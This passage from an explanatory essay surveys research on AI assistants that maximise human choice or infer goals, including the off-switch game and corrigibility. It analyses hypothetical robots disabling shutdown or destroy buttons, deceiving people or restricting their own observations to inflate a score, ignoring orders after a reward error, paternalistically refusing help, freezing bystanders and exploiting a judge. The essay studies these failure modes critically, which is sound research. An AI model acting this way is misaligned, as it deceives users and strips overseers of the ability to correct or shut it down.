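This realism requires the robot to have a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. If the list is biased, the measurement will be too. Suppose the designers list each of the six cupboards in storeroom A as a separate goal but list storeroom B as a single goal. Opening only A then gives the person 2.58 bits and opening only B gives 0, so a robot that can clear only one door will clear A.

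Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest treating every state in the robot's model as a goal. But the measure then depends on how finely the model divides up the world. Empowerment has the same weakness, because the person's actions have more distinct results in a model that distinguishes six cupboards. As Brown recognised, someone still has to decide which choices matter.

### Does more empowerment mean more reward?

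A person could have plenty of influence over things they don't care about. Myers and colleagues try to connect influence with reward in a theorem, which they believe is the first formal link between maximising the two. It says that, with a long enough horizon,

√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) × J,

where 𝓔 is effective empowerment and J is the average reward the person gets across many possible reward functions. The person is Boltzmann-rational with parameter β, and e is about 2.72. The rewards are on a scale that keeps J between 0 and 1.

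The same inequality implies that the average reward, J, is at least (e/β)√𝓔, where 𝓔 is effective empowerment measured with natural logarithms. If β is 10 and effective empowerment is 0.25, the average reward must be at least 0.136. If the robot raises effective empowerment to 0.36, the minimum rises to 0.163. But the average reward could still fall, say from 0.5 to 0.3, because both values are above their minimums. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every increase in effective empowerment helps the person.

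The guaranteed minimum also gets lower as people become more rational. If β were 100 and effective empowerment stayed at 0.25, the theorem would guarantee an average reward of only 0.014. Rational people could still do well, because this is only a lower bound.

Myers and colleagues assume that the possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states. They describe this as a person who might be trying any of a wide range of skills. In the corridor, standing on a particular floor tile would be as likely to matter as being in a storeroom. If there are 98 tiles and two storerooms, the storerooms account for 2% of the weight in the average. A robot could score well on this average while neglecting the only two places that anyone visits.

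They say the argument can work with other distributions of goals, but it then generally needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. To make that correction, the designers would need some of the information about goals that the method was meant to do without.

The long horizon creates a different difficulty. Suppose the person can retrace any step in the corridor, and γ is 0.999, so the horizon is about 1,000 steps. A wrong step that delays them by two steps would reduce what they can get by only about 0.002, from a maximum of 1. A person with β = 1 would then choose the right direction only 50.05% of the time. Their actions would give almost no information about where they were going, so their effective empowerment would be close to zero, and so would the minimum reward. Raising β to 1,000 would make them choose correctly 88% of the time, but it would also reduce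 e/β to 0.0027, so the theorem could hold and still guarantee the person little.

The last assumption is that some pair of policies, one for the person and one for the robot, gives every state a chance of occurring from the starting point. This rules out unreachable states, such as being inside a sealed room with no entrance.

The assumption doesn't rule out irreversible change. Suppose the robot can permanently brick up storeroom A or B. A robot that acted at random might do either, so both results are reachable from the start and the assumption holds.

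The proof, however, needs more than the stated assumption. It relies on the distant future becoming independent of the present state and action, whatever policies the person and the robot follow. That condition fails if an action today determines which of several permanent futures follows, such as which storeroom stays closed forever. The proof can still hold if a permanent change would happen sooner or later anyway, such as a bulb burning out that nobody can replace.

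Myers and colleagues mention that a world meets their assumption automatically if it keeps resetting to a random state, with every state possible. A training simulation can do this, so a storeroom bricked up there would stay closed only until the next reset. But value lock-in concerns changes that nobody can undo, and for those the proof does not guarantee that maximising effective empowerment protects people's interests.

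## What goes wrong when choice is the whole objective?

### Giving up options on purpose

People often give up options to get something they want, and an assistant that only protects their options can get in the way. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues call this perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. Their example is a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday.

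Suppose a couple can choose between eight holiday destinations, but would have only two if they had a baby. Their choice of destination would fall from 3 bits to 1. An assistant that maximised this number would have a reason to discourage them from having a child, because its score would not reflect how much they wanted one. Similarly, an autopilot that protects a pilot's options may hover when the pilot wants to land.

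A defender of choice maximisation could reply that the assistant has failed to count the futures that a child opens up for the couple. Many commitments also replace the options they take away. A medical student gives up years of free evenings and gains a wide choice of jobs. But some commitments permanently narrow a person's life, and people still make them gladly.

A commenter on a cross-post of Brown's essay, *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment*, argues that efficient long-term planning comes down to gaining empowerment, so an assistant can pursue empowerment for the long term without a precise model of what people value. In this view, the assistant would still need a model of short-term rewards, because people periodically want to "spend" some of their options. This position is reasonable, but it makes choice only part of the objective.

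Heitzig and Potham have a reply that keeps choice as the whole objective. Their metric counts a person's chances of achieving many possible goals, so an assistant that blocked every commitment would lower it. For example, a couple who can never have a child can't achieve the goal of having one. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to ask for confirmation before an irreversible step, but to obey in the end.

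In one example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, but asks for the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot can obey at once or ask for one or more confirmations, and it starts again if the answers conflict. Each exchange takes one step, and each step reduces the value of success by 1%. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the robot asks once. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't account for human error.

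However, the robot in this example has bound itself to obey and ignores everything that happens after the decision. A robot that planned further ahead would also count the years of reduced options that follow, and the example doesn't show how it would treat the couple.

### How many choices are there in an apple?

The number of options depends on which results count as different, as with the six cupboards in storeroom A. Brown asks whether an assistant that cuts someone's apple into eighths gives them more choice, because there are more pieces to pick up, or less, because they can no longer have the apple whole.

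Whether an assistant that maximises choice should cut up a person's apple depends on which results it counts as different and whether the person has a knife. Suppose the person has no knife, and the assistant counts each combination of pieces taken as a different result. The whole apple can only be taken or left, which gives two results, or 1 bit. Eight slices give 2⁸ = 256 results, or 8 bits, so the assistant cuts the apple. If it counts only whether the person has taken any apple, both cases give 1 bit and it has no reason to cut. If the person has a knife, they can produce all 256 results themselves and can also keep the apple whole. Cutting it would remove options, so the assistant leaves it alone.

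Whoever writes the description therefore decides what the assistant will do before it calculates anything. In a grid world, the person's position is an obvious description. Position works less well for most of life because, as Brown points out, a conversation can go well or badly without anyone moving.

Treating every state as a goal doesn't solve this, because slicing the apple adds states. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham rejected the idea partly for that reason, although their August 2026 version offers it as an alternative.

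They also suggest taking the list from language models, which have learned what people generally want. Most of the 256 combinations of slices would reduce to a few recognisable goals, such as eating the apple or sharing it. This seems the most practical answer, and it requires no data about the particular person. But the assistant would depend on an estimate of what people want, which choice maximisation was supposed to avoid. The goal of keeping the apple whole to paint it may be missing from the list, just as the fuse box was.

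### Levers that do nothing

Brown considers people empowered only if they believe they are, and so measures empowerment by the actions they think they can take and the futures they can imagine. An attractive consequence is that an assistant can empower someone in a room with a closed door and a lever by telling them that the lever opens the door.

The score depends on the choices a person believes they have, so it rises from 0 bits to 1 bit when someone who saw no way out comes to believe the lever works, even if the lever does nothing. Brown expects most of the statements that would maximise this measure to be false.

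The reply is that an assistant that lies loses the person's trust, and an assistant that nobody believes can't raise anyone's empowerment by telling them things. Brown suggests that over many dealings, the best strategy may have to include statements the person can verify.

The risk of losing someone's trust deters only the lies that the person is likely to discover in time. It works for the lever, because the person will pull it at once, but less well for claims that are hard to check. Suppose a lie adds 1 bit to the assistant's score today, while honest advice would add 0.2 bits in each of the next 20 conversations, or 4 bits in total. If the person would stop listening after discovering the lie, lying gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of discovery is below 25%. A false promise that a savings plan will let someone retire early could go undiscovered for decades. The assistant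 also has little to lose by lying in its last conversation with someone.

A better defence is to score what the person can really do. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham predict the person's behaviour from the person's beliefs, but calculate the person's power from the robot's own estimate of what would happen. Someone who believes the broken lever works will pull it and stay in the room, so the robot gets no credit for the lie. It still gets credit for telling them about a working lever, because they will then use it.

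This doesn't remove every reason to deceive. Suppose two farmers share a reservoir, and each will save water only if they expect the other to. If neither expects the other to save, the reservoir runs dry. A robot could falsely tell each farmer that the other has promised to save water, and both would then have more water to use as they liked. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might manipulate people's expectations of one another in this way. They suggest penalising the robot for any gap between people's beliefs about each other and its own predictions, which would also give it a reason to share those predictions.

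Myers and colleagues warned that an assistant might also inflate its score without deceiving anyone, by restricting its own observations. Suppose a person always presses a left-hand button in the kitchen and a right-hand button in the bedroom, and neither button does anything. A robot that watches throughout already knows which room the person is in, so the choice of button gives it no further information about where they will be next, and the person's effective empowerment is 0. But if the robot looks away before the press and looks back afterwards, the choice of button reveals which room it will find them in. If the person spends half their time in each room, the score can be as high as 1 bit, even though the buttons do nothing.

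The robot's model of the world can cause similar errors. Heitzig and Potham worry about "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model, particularly of how people behave. For instance, a robot that overestimates people's ability to handle options could get a high score by offering more than they can cope with. Heitzig and Potham want independent teams to look for such faults. They also advise against fully maximising the metric, since it will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. Other researchers recommend the same caution for flawed reward functions, and in both cases it is difficult to know when to stop.

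### The bystander in the room

When an assistant has to consider more than one person, someone must decide whose choices count. Myers and colleagues note that their method can easily target one individual, and that reversing a sign would make the assistant reduce a person's empowerment, which someone could use against political opponents.

An AI assistant can harm other people even when no one intends it. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies an assistant that serves one person, the user, while another person, the bystander, pursues a goal in the same space. For example, a hospital robot that helps a nurse also moves among patients.

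An assistant counts as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over time is lower than it would be with a reference assistant. The total is averaged over everything that might happen, and later steps count for slightly less. In the experiments, the reference assistant picks its actions at random.

Their theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's total by at least a set amount and lower the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be the extra number of these actions that the assistant takes compared with the reference assistant, again with later ones counting for less. Let ε be the most that all other differences between the two assistants could add to the bystander's total. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

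ηδ > ε.

If the assistant takes five extra trade-off actions and each reduces the bystander's total by 0.4 bits, the bystander loses 2 bits. If everything else adds at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. This simple arithmetic can't predict how often disempowerment will happen, but it shows that the result depends on how the assistant behaves, so two assistants in the same room can have very different effects on the bystander.

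Yang and colleagues tested this in Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated environments they built. In the 2025 version of the paper, they used four hand-designed grids, and assistants trained on four different measures of choice all increased the user's influence and reduced the bystander's. For the 2026 revision, they generated 400 random five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The user starts in a confined space beside boxes. The user and the bystander are each rewarded for reaching their own goal, and neither needs the other to fail.

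Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of assistant. One can only push boxes next to it, and another can push and pull them. A third has no body and can move any box at any time, and a fourth can also freeze the bystander for three steps. They trained each kind either to maximise the user's empowerment or to pursue the user's goal, and tested each combination on 100 layouts. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

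| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates range from 27% to 96%, and both extremes come from the assistant that can freeze people. The difference between the objectives could easily be chance for the assistants with bodies, but it is much too large to be chance for the two without. More capability didn't always raise the rate. Under empowerment maximisation, it fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box, perhaps because the assistant had more ways to help the user that left the bystander alone.

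Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-pursuing assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and stops them by freezing the bystander. The other assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already allows for those movements. The paper calls the goal-pursuing assistant's objective goal inference, but that assistant can observe the user's goal, according to an appendix, so wrong guesses don't account for the 96%.

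These results are bad for both approaches, but worse for goal pursuit. A designer who gave up choice maximisation to protect bystanders could easily end up harming them more.

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One that couldn't pull boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged the boxes into a narrow gap and stayed in it. When the bystander started behind a box in a corner, an assistant left the box in place because moving it never helped the user.

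That last case shows a weakness in the definition. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so an assistant that does nothing for the bystander counts as disempowering them, even if they would have been just as stuck with no assistant. The percentages therefore include failure to help as well as active harm. They also come from small grids with simulated people who never adapt to the assistant's behaviour.

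One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on another 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less. A user who pays for an assistant may not want this trade-off, and Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

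### Protecting the last choice

A plain sum also permits very unequal trades, because the assistant could take everything from the bystander if the user gained slightly more. Heitzig and Potham designed their objective to prevent this. The latest version, which Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026, combines the power of everyone affected as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is one person's power in bits (the earlier version's W) and the sum runs over all the people. Each person adds a penalty of 2^(−ξI), which shrinks as their power grows, and the robot tries to keep the total penalty small. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the robot favours people with little power.

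Suppose ξ is 1 and two people each have 1 bit of power, meaning a free choice between two options. Each adds a penalty of ½, for a total of 1. If the robot takes away the first person's choice, their power falls to 0 and their penalty rises to 1. The second person's penalty can shrink but never reaches zero, so the total is above 1 however much power they gain. Even if the second person gains 19 bits, and can choose between about a million options, the total is 1.000001. A robot that maximised the plain sum of power would make this trade, because the sum would rise from 2 bits to 20.

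The formula is less strict about taking options from people who have many. At ξ = 1, the robot can take one option from someone who has 100 if it gives two more to another person with 100, or five more to someone with 200.

But the protection of a person's last choice weakens as more people benefit from its loss. With three people at 1 bit each, the total penalty is 1.5. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits, the total is 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so the robot makes the trade. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k other people, who start with 1 bit each, can't make up for one person losing their last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. That limit is one other person at ξ = 1, three at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3.

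Protecting one person against a million others would require a ξ of about 20. At that value, someone with 1 bit adds a penalty about a million times larger than someone with 2 bits, so the robot would disregard almost everyone except the least powerful. Designers of a system serving a whole country would have to choose between that and letting the majority's gains outweigh the loss of someone's last choice.

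The formula follows from a list of conditions. One is that adding an all-powerful person shouldn't change the total. Another is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should improve it, as long as the stronger person still has more. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that every individual has some minimal rights.

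The formula can protect someone's last choice only if the robot's model represents it as a choice. If the list of goals treats the only two things a person can do as the same goal, that person already has 0 bits, and the formula gives the robot no reason to protect the choice. The total also leaves out the robot's own power. Heitzig and Potham mention a robot that does research and shares its findings with a person who can't understand all of them, so the robot gains more power than the person does.

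### Is it neutral to preserve options?

Choice maximisation appeals to people who don't want to build their own values into an AI. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that it avoids this because, whatever else people value, they want more options, such as the chance of more wealth, health and power. People can usually leave an option unused, so an assistant that adds one doesn't seem to take sides.

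*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how AI assistants disempower people in real conversations. It argues against training assistants to embody "good" values set in advance, because each person has to discover their own. An assistant that keeps options open gives people time to do that.

The opposing view is that preferring more options is itself a value. The argument that more options appeal to everyone makes an exception for "culture specific social stigmas", but a monk who has taken a vow of poverty would probably say he is following his values rather than a stigma. Some people also want fewer options because they don't trust themselves to choose well, like the woman who asked her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food.

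*Who's in Charge?* also gives a reason to think that options are the wrong thing to measure. It defines a form of empowerment that depends on whether outcomes fit the person's own values, not on the person's capacities. In its example, a conversation with an assistant pushes someone, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should override protecting the environment. They can still vote either way, so a count of their options would stay the same.

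Choice maximisation can bring back the paternalism that Brown hoped to avoid. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to give a person something dangerous only if it predicts that they are unlikely to harm themselves with it, because an injury would reduce their power later. A robot like this might refuse to help someone climb a mountain. The climber would find this as meddlesome as a refusal based on a judgement that climbing is bad for them.

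The second answer is more convincing. An assistant can be neutral between the goals on its list and still take a position on how much options matter, whose options matter most and how much risk is acceptable. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and call the parameters that determine these positions "normative". If designers fixed these parameters permanently, they would lock in a set of values. People could still live in many different ways, but they couldn't choose a different balance between freedom and safety, or between their own choices and other people's.

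They might not be able to get rid of the robot either. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and each working button adds 1 bit because it gives them another choice. The robot will usually disable the destroy button, since the person would permanently lose 10 bits if it were destroyed. It will leave the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. Designers could put both buttons beyond the robot's control, but they would then be relying on a fixed rule to protect a choice that the robot's objective gives it a reason to remove.

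## Is it enough for the assistant to stay uncertain about the goal?

An assistant that knows it could be wrong about a person's goal has a reason to keep options open and accept correction, even if its objective includes no measure of choice. If that reason were strong enough, designers would not need to add one. How strong the reason is depends on how much the assistant expects to learn from the person and whether its model of the person is right.

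### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the assistance game between a human and a robot. The human knows the parameter θ, which encodes what they want, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. At each step both players see the state s and choose actions, a_H and a_R, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. For example, if someone wants coffee, the robot should bring it to them without wanting coffee itself.

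The human does better when the robot understands θ, so she has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning models her as acting alone, so it assumes she would never do this.

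That assumption limits what a robot can learn. Suppose the corridor robot thinks it equally likely that a person wants only storeroom A or would be happy with either room. Someone who wants only A always steps left, and someone happy with either steps left half the time. After one step left, the probability that the person wants only A is 2/3, and it would be no higher if the person were perfectly reliable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. It also gives conditions under which the person and the robot can reach an optimal solution if the person chooses actions to inform the robot and the robot interprets them that way.

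### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the same research group, applies the idea to shutdown. A robot with a plan has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can announce the plan and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

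Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot waits, a person who makes no mistakes allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6. If the probability is 0.95, acting is worth 0.90 and waiting is worth 0.95. The advantage of waiting equals the probability that the plan is bad, so it shrinks as the robot becomes more confident but disappears only at complete certainty.

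Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always makes the right decision, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes about the plan's value. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot gives up nothing to learn from the person's decision, and information gained this way can't lower the expected value of a good decision.

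The result depends on whether the switch-off is related to the plan's value. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would only risk losing a good plan, so the robot would have a reason to prevent being switched off.

An uncertain robot also has a reason to keep other options open. In the corridor, a robot that gave A a probability of 0.95 dropped the crate in front of B, which would save the person five seconds if they wanted A but delay them by a minute if they wanted B. If the robot could spend two seconds asking first, it would save the person 0.95 × 5 − 2 = 2.75 seconds on average, compared with 1.75 for dropping the crate without asking. It would therefore ask, and leave B's door clear until it had an answer. At a probability of 0.99, asking saves 2.95 seconds and dropping the crate saves 4.35, so the robot would drop the crate without asking.

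*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to language-model assistants, which have to decide whether a request is unclear enough to justify a clarifying question.

### When the person makes mistakes

The robot has less reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes. Suppose the person decides wrongly one time in ten, whether the plan is good or bad. If the robot gives the plan a 0.95 chance of being good, waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.85. Acting is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

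| Probability that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a faultless person | Waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

If the plan is good with probability p and the person errs with probability e, acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − e. The robot stops deferring when p is above 1 − e, because its own judgement is then, by its estimate, more reliable than the person's.

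Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For beliefs that follow a normal distribution, they derive a formula for the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's estimate of the plan's value. E[π′] is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving a plan rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. If the person presses the switch at random, E[π′] is zero. A robot that expects the plan to be worth 1 then loses 0.1 by waiting for someone who stops it 10% of the time.

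Designers could make the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies, so that it defers more. But this would also make it less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

Even a human who reasons perfectly can make a bad decision if the robot has seen something they haven't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot with private information sometimes avoids shutdown when both follow the best possible joint strategy. Letting the human and robot exchange a limited amount of information never reduces their expected reward, but it can make the robot defer less.

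### A sign error

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes this definition from Soares and colleagues, who introduced the problem of corrigibility in 2015. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey argues that assistance games make a system corrigible only if its designers have made no serious mistake in its model of rewards.

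In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The order changes which value the robot thinks is likely, but not what it does. The robot causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average, which is more than the person can gain in any game.

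A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on. The theorem about faultless people doesn't apply, since it assumes the robot's beliefs about rewards are correct.

If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the person can order the safe action, then shut the robot down if it disobeys. This scores 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest. But if the faulty robot can avoid situations where the button works, it will. Rewarding it heavily for shutting down makes even a correct robot shut down for no reason. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain, for instance because the robot can reuse the button's parts.

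Carey concludes that a robot needs a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and that the robot must have no incentive to remove it. The module should work even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

A richer model of what people care about can help. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less than it should, while one with irrelevant extra features obeys more. But Bobu and colleagues pointed out that a richer set of goals also makes it harder for a robot to notice that the right goal is missing.

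Carey discusses another safeguard, which is to have the robot follow orders for a trial period and check whether its model would have predicted them. If the model would have failed to predict them, the robot obeys from then on. In Carey's counterexample, the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts every order perfectly, passes the test and then chooses the bad action every time.

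### When the robot has learned enough

The essay *updated deference* argues that a robot may not defer to people even while it is still uncertain about what they want. If it can learn what they want by watching them, it may prefer to finish learning and then act, instead of letting them switch it off.

The off-switch calculation shows how this could happen. When the robot gives its plan a 0.6 chance of being good and the person errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.50 and acting at once 0.20. If the robot could instead disable the switch, go on observing people, and eventually judge the plan correctly 95% of the time, that would be worth 0.6 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.55. The robot would therefore disable the switch while still quite unsure about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about the plan only from the person's decision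 at the switch.

If the robot's model is sound, disabling the switch benefits the person by 0.05. But its model may be wrong in a way that observation can't correct. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips, but doesn't know their favourite colour. It has a reason to listen to people until they tell it the colour. After that, it has nothing more to learn from them and no reason to let them stop it.

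Stuart Russell, a co-author of both assistance-game papers, objects in a reply included in the essay that this AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. He says an AI with a broader prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that if its final estimate were only 0.1% off, people would still get 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

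Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the approach, argues that the AI will stop observing while still uncertain about the goal, once more evidence is no longer worth gathering. It will then act on the average of the goals it still considers possible. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself from the start. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write down to end with an average far from what people value.

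According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a model of human values that nothing can correct. Some earlier results suggest it could. The corridor robot never considered the fuse box, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from their mistakes. Russell's 99.9% measures the error by its effect on outcomes, but in Marklund and colleagues' three-state world, a small error in the reward function was enough to produce the worst possible policy.

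But these results don't establish Yudkowsky's claim about every known learning rule. Uncertainty protects people against mistakes that the robot's model allows for, but it can't replace a shutdown mechanism that works when the model is wrong.

Uncertainty doesn't prevent lock-in either. The original assistance game treats the person's goal, θ, as fixed, so even a robot that is unsure what someone wants can't represent a change of mind. Suppose someone takes one step towards A every morning for 100 mornings and then comes to want B. Each step changes the odds by the same factor, so they would have to step towards B on another 100 mornings just to bring the robot back to even odds.

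*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that people express in ordinary language and revise over time. In three open-ended tasks, an assistant that tracked goals explicitly followed people's preferences better than assistants that relied on the conversation alone. But, as in Bob's case, tracking a change in someone's preferences doesn't settle whether to serve the old ones or the new ones. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assume that the person has one.

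### Inference that never updates

Goal inference and choice maximisation can recommend the same action when the assistant knows nothing about the person's goal. Suppose V_g is how well a person with goal g could do after the assistant's next action. An assistant that infers goals chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(g) V_g,

where P(g) is its current probability for each goal. Before it has any evidence, it may consider all the goals equally likely. It then maximises the plain average of what the person could achieve across the whole list. POWER is an average of this kind, and Heitzig and Potham's metric would rank actions in the same order if ζ were 1.

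Suppose the corridor robot can clear door A alone or take longer and clear both doors. Clearing A alone is worth 1 if the person wants A and 0 if they want B. Clearing both is worth 0.9 in either case because of the delay. If the two goals are equally likely, clearing A alone is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot clears both. After the person has taken three steps towards A, clearing A alone is worth 0.95 on average, so the robot clears only A. A choice maximiser that kept weighting the two goals equally would clear both doors every morning, much like a robot that inferred goals but never updated its estimate of what the person wants.

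The likeness depends on the person being able to act on their own goal afterwards. If the robot has to fetch the item itself and can't learn anything more, it gains nothing from keeping both rooms open, because no one will choose between them later with better information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such an agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that the average reward function was the right one.

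The likeness also fails for empowerment, because mutual information isn't the same as average value. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) explains that mutual information reflects both how well someone controls outcomes and how varied those outcomes are. Suppose a person is equally likely to want any of four rooms, and a robot can give them one of two kinds of access. The first lets them reliably reach two of the rooms but never the others. The second lets them try for any room and get there 60% of the time, otherwise ending up in one of the other three at random.

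The average value is 0.5 with the first kind of access and 0.6 with the second, so a goal-inferring robot with no evidence about the goal would choose the second. Empowerment is 1 bit with the first and about 0.40 bits with the second, so a robot that maximised empowerment would choose the first. Heitzig and Potham's metric at ζ = 2 also favours the first, with 1 bit against 0.53 for the second. The approaches can therefore disagree even when every goal is known to be equally likely. The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* doesn't rule out this disagreement, because it gives only a lower bound on average reward.

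A choice maximiser that never updates can't become overconfident about a person's goal, so its reason to preserve their options doesn't fade in the same way. But this doesn't make it corrigible. As *updated deference* points out, an AI with uncertainty it can't resolve behaves as if it had a fixed objective. A choice maximiser has a fixed objective from the start, so if its designers realise they chose the wrong measure of choice, it has no reason to treat their objection as evidence about what it should maximise. Heitzig and Potham's robot, which usually disables the button that would destroy it, shows how this could become a problem.

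### Assistance games with many possible goals

Earlier experiments on assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, partly because planning under uncertainty takes so much computation. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a Minecraft-like world of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct change to a block earns a point, and each incorrect change loses one.

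An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses about where to put blocks were usually wrong. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The algorithm then simulates possible sequences of actions and learns to choose the ones that work best. The assistant trained this way built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158.

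Laidlaw and colleagues also tested ways to simulate the person. A model similar to a Boltzmann-rational person built far too well, completing 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. The most useful model combined planning with imitation of five people over 18 recorded sessions, and completed 26%. These results are a reason for caution about the standard model of human choice, although a small amount of human data was enough to improve on it here.

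They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by imitation, using methods similar to the early stages of chatbot training. With the improved simulated person, the imitation-trained assistant reduced the number of building actions from 245 to 241, and AssistanceZero reduced it to 179. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

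The assistant learned to take correction without a separate rule for it. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person removed one extra block, the assistant removed the rest, as the theory predicts of an assistant that treats corrections as information. But the experiment had no off switch. The developers could also score every block during training because they had the plans, and nobody has a similar plan of what people want from life.

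Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game. They suggest using assistance games to train language models. One model would play a person with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low score from the judge, which would reduce the incentive to deceive. But the judge's score would be a proxy objective too, and the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

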